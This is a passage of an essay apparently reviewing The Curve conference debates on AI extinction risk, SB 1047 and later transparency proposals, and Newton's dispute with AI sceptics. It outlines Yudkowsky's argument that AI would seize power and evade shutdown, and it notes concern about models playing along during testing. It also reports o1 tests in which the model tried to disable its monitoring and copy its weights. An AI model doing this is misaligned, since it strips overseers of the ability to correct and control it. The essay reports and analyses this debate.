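The team has since turned from forecasting to policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. The team's own proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that Kokotajlo discussed on a podcast listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. The variant with the American-led pause shares the plan's name. Playing that variant is a harder test of the plan than writing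 a story about it, because the other players have no reason to make the plan succeed.

Others have tried much larger games. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by someone who had attended an early preview of D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame* in Berkeley, describes about 40 players representing AI companies, investors and the Chinese government. Kokotajlo's team advertised in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* for a developer to build a version for millions of players, with language models playing the other characters. Such a version could also run the same opening hundreds of times with one assumption changed, which would be impractical with groups of busy people, but the results would depend on how well language models can imitate characters such as a president.

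## Extinction risk and regulation: the sessions and the essays that followed

Newton best remembered Yudkowsky's hour-long Q&A, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". Ten months later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book with the same title. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. On Hard Fork, Newton summarised Yudkowsky's view that almost any superintelligence people could build would enslave, hurt or kill them, so they should probably not build one.

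### Yudkowsky's argument

By his own account in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he has worked since 2001 on how to shape a powerful AI's preferences so that it "does not kill everyone". Newton and Roose retold one scenario from the session but little of the reasoning behind it, which Yudkowsky has set out many times elsewhere. It goes roughly like this:

1. Companies train AI models instead of designing them part by part. Training produces an enormous set of weights that behaves usefully, but nobody can reliably tell from the weights what the model is aiming at.
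2. Training rewards behaviour, so an AI can learn what its makers want without coming to want it too. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution, which selected people for having surviving children and ended up with people who use contraception. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described this as the difference between knowing what your creator wants and wanting it yourself.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off. An AI that was merely indifferent to people would therefore have a reason to take power from them.
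4. A superintelligence would win that conflict, because it would be far better than people at planning, science and persuasion.
5. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. The method has to work the first time, on a system more capable than any they have tested it on.

The word "anyone" in the title matters because the danger extends beyond whoever builds the AI. As in the tabletop exercise, one side's caution achieves little if a rival carries on.

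The scenario Yudkowsky gave the room illustrates the fourth step. He said running away to a cabin wouldn't help, because the AI could find you there. It might send a drone, or you might start coughing one day and be dead a few days later. Newton said he could see the movie in his mind. Yudkowsky's critics are more likely to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence soon, or that it would be hostile. Few of them think they could hide from a hostile one.

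The second step is probably the most important point of disagreement. Evolution couldn't inspect people's motives or correct them, whereas developers can test a model, retrain it and teach it from text full of human values. The usual answer is that an AI with bad goals may behave well while it is being tested. Kokotajlo also worried about this, saying in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* that companies might end up with a system that was "just playing along and biding its time".

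The fifth step depends heavily on how fast takeoff happens, because a gradual takeoff would let people learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky doubts that methods developed on AIs too weak to take over will keep working on AIs that could.

Mowshowitz also attended the session and noticed several places where his own model differs a lot from Yudkowsky's, though he didn't list them. He also wondered how Yudkowsky could explain himself better, and learned that Yudkowsky was already working on this. In *Bending the Curve* (2025), his account of the conference's second edition, Mowshowitz wrote that humanity will probably need serious international coordination or other measures that require sacrifices at some point to keep control of the future.

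### Whether the safety camp had earned belief

Newton took the safety camp seriously because of its record. He said on Hard Fork that more than a decade earlier, its members had seen advances in neural networks and correctly predicted that very powerful models would follow. Roose respected their consistency but thought they had a "crying wolf" problem. Some of them had expected GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to be dangerous, and it wasn't. They had similar fears about GPT-3 and GPT-4, and open letters calling for a pause followed. Most people saw scams, deepfakes and some threat to their jobs, but nothing that looked like the end of the world. Roose thought the camp needed better evidence.

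They can both be right, because they were judging different predictions. Let *S* be the event that someone builds a superintelligence, *M* that its goals are misaligned, and *C* that it then destroys humanity. Then

chance of extinction this way = P(*S*) × P(*M* given *S*) × P(*C* given *S* and *M*)

The camp foresaw the rise of neural networks, which is good evidence of its judgement about the first factor but much weaker evidence about the other two. Suppose Newton had put the three at 10%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to a 1% chance of extinction. If he raised the first to 60% because of the camp's record, the chance of extinction would rise to 6%. That is easily enough to justify more reporting on the subject, but it is far below the certainty of "everyone dies".

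Roose's complaint also lumps together people with different fears. Much of the worry about GPT-2 was that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Yudkowsky's argument is about machines far more capable than GPT-2, so GPT-2's harmlessness barely counts against it. But if the first decisive test of his argument would also be the last, he can't offer the public the kind of proof Roose wanted. He can only offer evidence for the argument's separate steps, such as experiments in which a model resists being switched off.

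Roose half-jokingly suggested a film instead. He said most people get their ideas about AI from *The Terminator* or *Her* and would be baffled by a weekend of talk about paperclip maximisers, imaginary AIs whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. A good film would make the danger easier to picture, but it would not make it more likely. Roose thought optimists should make films too.

He also pointed out how influential the safety camp had been. Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of building superintelligence, introduced DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, which helped DeepMind get its early funding. DeepMind is now one of the companies trying to build superintelligence.

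People's sincerity impressed Roose most. He had met someone who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected money to mean nothing after AGI, and someone else who was getting fit because they thought being clever would no longer bring status. People said the same things around the fire at night as they did when raising money. Roose thought they might be "sincerely wrong", and the weekend didn't really change his view of where AI was heading, but it had more effect on Newton. Newton admitted he had never fully committed to the idea that superintelligence could arrive within about five years, and resolved to make the subject more central to his reporting.

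### SB 1047 and what might replace it

The policy sessions dealt with much smaller steps than a ban on superintelligence. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. Opponents feared that the threat of lawsuits would stop companies from publishing model weights. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how risky their uses were.

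At the conference, Michaël Trazzi showed a rough cut of his documentary about SB 1047. In *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, he traced the bill back to September 2023, when state senator Scott Wiener published a statement of intent to attract co-sponsors. Most people only started paying attention the following May. Views also differed within the AI industry. At Anthropic, employees worried about safety wanted to support the bill, while Amazon, a major investor, had concerns about it.

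Trazzi rushed the cut to have it ready for The Curve, and later could not use much of that editing. The finished 30-minute film appeared on YouTube in May 2025 and drew about 20,000 views there in its first weeks. He later wished he had spent more time explaining AI safety and AI regulation, since many viewers had never heard of the bill. Roose had noticed much the same problem at the conference.

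Mowshowitz had a good talk over the weekend about several topics with Ball, who had opposed SB 1047. Ball was open to other rules, and that autumn he and Kokotajlo proposed four in an article for *Time*. Companies building the most advanced AI would have to disclose important new capabilities they found during training, publish the goals or specification they were training a model to follow, and publish their analysis of the risks and their case that the model was safe. The fourth rule would legally protect employees who raised the alarm. Ball and Kokotajlo also discussed the article with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution.

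Kokotajlo had personal reasons to care about the last of these. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, risking shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI changed its policy after a public outcry, and he kept the shares. Ball came to the same proposals from a nearly opposite view. He thinks rules often worsen the problem they are meant to solve, so he has reason to prefer a rule that mainly requires companies to disclose information.

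Labenz liked the proposals but doubted that companies would always follow them in good faith, and he also wanted compulsory testing by outsiders. Publishing a bad safety plan exposes a company to criticism but doesn't stop it going ahead. SB 1047 would have given the state somewhat more power to act. Yudkowsky would regard either approach as hopelessly inadequate, because he thinks no company has a plan that would work.

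That podcast wasn't recorded at The Curve. Labenz's introduction refers to a second Trump administration, but the interview itself seems to predate the election. Ball and Kokotajlo took part in a later filmed "anti-debate", which the episode list of *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* dates to 1 April 2026. By then Ball had co-written the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and left the White House. In *Anti-Debate*, Boeree (2026) asked them whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. After some ordinary debate, each man had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own and look for a solution they could share.

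The organisers posted talks from the 2025 conference, as Second Thoughts announced, but a commenter on *Bending the Curve* searched for videos of earlier editions and found none. Mowshowitz recalls that in the policy talk of 2024 people were "debating tradeoffs". By 2025, he thought, American politics had left so little room that the measures with any chance of passing had almost no downside.

He also went to the panel on journalism and a small discussion afterwards. He came away thinking professional journalists had very different ideas from his about what they owe their sources and the people they write about. Newton's next essay started an argument about those obligations.

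### Newton's case against the sceptics

On 5 December 2024, Newton wrote in Platformer that AI's critics fall into two camps. The first thinks AI "is fake and sucks", and he associated it with outsiders who write newsletters and post on social media. The second, in which he included himself, thinks AI is "real and dangerous", and he associated it with people who build or study AI. By "real" he meant a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry.

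As evidence, he first cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and technology companies' plans to spend about a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. He then listed ten things AI had done in 2024, including piecing together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh and restoring the voice of a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles.

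The number of users is the strongest of this evidence, because people seldom return every week to a product that does nothing for them. Spending is weaker evidence, because although Newton argued that technology investors are usually right on the whole, he also mentioned crypto and clean technology, where many of them had been wrong together. Newton had said that by "AI" he meant generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, but Marcus suspected that some of the systems on the list were other kinds of AI.

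Newton's main argument against Marcus was that later models no longer made the errors he had pointed out. Marcus had mocked GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's absurd solutions to everyday problems, but GPT-4 got all of his old prompts right. Newton borrowed Scott Alexander's description of the pattern, in which a critic says that some task requires true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critic then finds a slightly harder task.

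This evidence that AI is "real" doesn't show that it is "dangerous" in Yudkowsky's sense. As evidence of danger, Newton first cited Amazon's chief security officer, who said attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. That count doesn't show how many attempts involved generative AI. Newton's second example, OpenAI's report on tests of its new reasoning model, o1, was more relevant. When o1 was led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time. When it found memos about its replacement by a new model, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 2% of cases.

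Newton thought this was no reason to panic, since OpenAI had given the model free rein. But the tests support the third step of Yudkowsky's argument, because o1 sometimes treated avoiding shutdown as a way to reach its goal. They provide much less evidence about the second step, because the testers gave o1 its goal.

### The critics reply

Newton had emailed Marcus before publishing, and Marcus answered that companies train new models on the examples he publishes, so the models pass those but "miss slight variations". Fixing one error is different from building a system that no longer makes errors of that kind. He was also unimpressed that scaling had worked so far, writing that "babies double in size every month or two until they don't".

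Newton's essay was online two hours after Marcus sent his notes. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus objected most strongly to a passage linking him with the view that superintelligence may never come and that large language models will fade as NFTs did. He had told Newton by email that AGI would come but needed new ideas. Newton did write that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake, but that his arguments are useful to people who do. Marcus compared this to saying that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but some murderers like her music.

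His complaint is fair. The two men also agreed on a surprising amount. Both wanted a dedicated AI regulator, and both thought nobody could guarantee that a model would be honest or harmless. Marcus added that even a 5% chance he was wrong about diminishing returns would be reason enough to prepare at once, starting with a global treaty. That puts him closer to the safety camp on policy than Newton's division suggests.

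The division also leaves out the possibility that AI is dangerous because it works badly. Marcus gave the example of an AI that invents facts and helps choose targets for weapons. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, described two ways a technology can fail. It can work as intended but on a scale that has unexpected results, or it can spread into important institutions before anyone has fixed its flaws. Newton's "real and dangerous" covers only the first. Karpf's example of the second was ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Police departments spent millions on it, but he thought it always made too many errors to be relied on.

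In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, Ongweso (2024) wrote that Newton's focus on whether people use chatbots would make him overlook deepfakes, propaganda and the industry's finances. Newton had mentioned harms, but only briefly.

In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, described eight groups of sceptics, plus Marcus, who fits several of them. The groups include cognitive scientists, teachers, defenders of human art, and scholars who study how technology reinforces oppression. He judged that seven of the groups did not believe AI was fake or that it sucked, and that the eighth, "neo-Luddite" commentators including the writer Ed Zitron, "kind of" did. When Riley pressed Newton for sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and *Pivot to AI*, a site run by two others in the same group.

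The "fake" camp exists, but Newton mistook one part of scepticism for most of it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, accused Zitron of doubting almost everything, including whether AI has any uses and whether the reported revenue is real. Doubts about the technology are easy to confuse with doubts about the finances, but a product can work very well and still lose money. In Carnegie Endowment's *AI's biggest skeptic sees a bubble*, the interviewer Jon Bateman distinguished critics of the technology, such as Marcus, from critics of the finances, such as Zitron.

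Paris Marx was more hostile to the safety camp itself. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Marx called AGI a science-fiction dream and argued that OpenAI's Sam Altman promoted the idea of superintelligence because taking it seriously leads to regulation that suits the industry. Marx may be partly right, since rules about future machines can distract from harm caused by present ones. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill written largely by people worried about catastrophe, so companies don't welcome all the regulation that such fears produce.

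Newton answered his critics in *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, published in Platformer. According to Karpf, Newton still considered his framing fair. Marcus replied in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that he had never denied that models were improving, only that they were improving as fast as before. He challenged Newton to invite him, Ongweso and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane onto Hard Fork.

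### Which claims have held up

Newton was right that AI was real. By late 2026 more than a billion people used it, and models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He had also feared what would happen when freely downloadable models caught up with o1. Less than two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1.

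Marcus's point about published examples is still good advice for test designers, but it has failed as a general explanation of what models can do. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and the models can't have been trained on those solutions because they didn't exist yet.

Marcus's record on scaling is more mixed. He told Newton that if generative AI kept improving, the cause would probably be something beyond more data and computing power. That was a reasonable guess, since much of the later progress came from better algorithms and from training models such as o1 to reason through problems at length. But these were still large language models, and the five-year slowdown he had often speculated about didn't happen. In his second reply, he cited 18 months of modest gains as evidence that progress had slowed, but progress then sped up. He is right that most exponential growth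 ends eventually, but that doesn't help predict when it will end.

It is still unclear whether the investment will pay off. Marcus thought it unlikely, and noted that OpenAI didn't expect a profit before 2029. Use has grown rapidly, but the companies' spending has also grown enormously, so the growth in use doesn't prove him wrong.

The arguments of critics who stressed present harms have held up best, because most of these critics never assumed AI would stay weak. Karpf admitted that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3. He asked whether a system was good enough for the job it was bought to do, and hospitals and police forces still have to judge that case by case. He recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years; ten years later, hospitals still need them.
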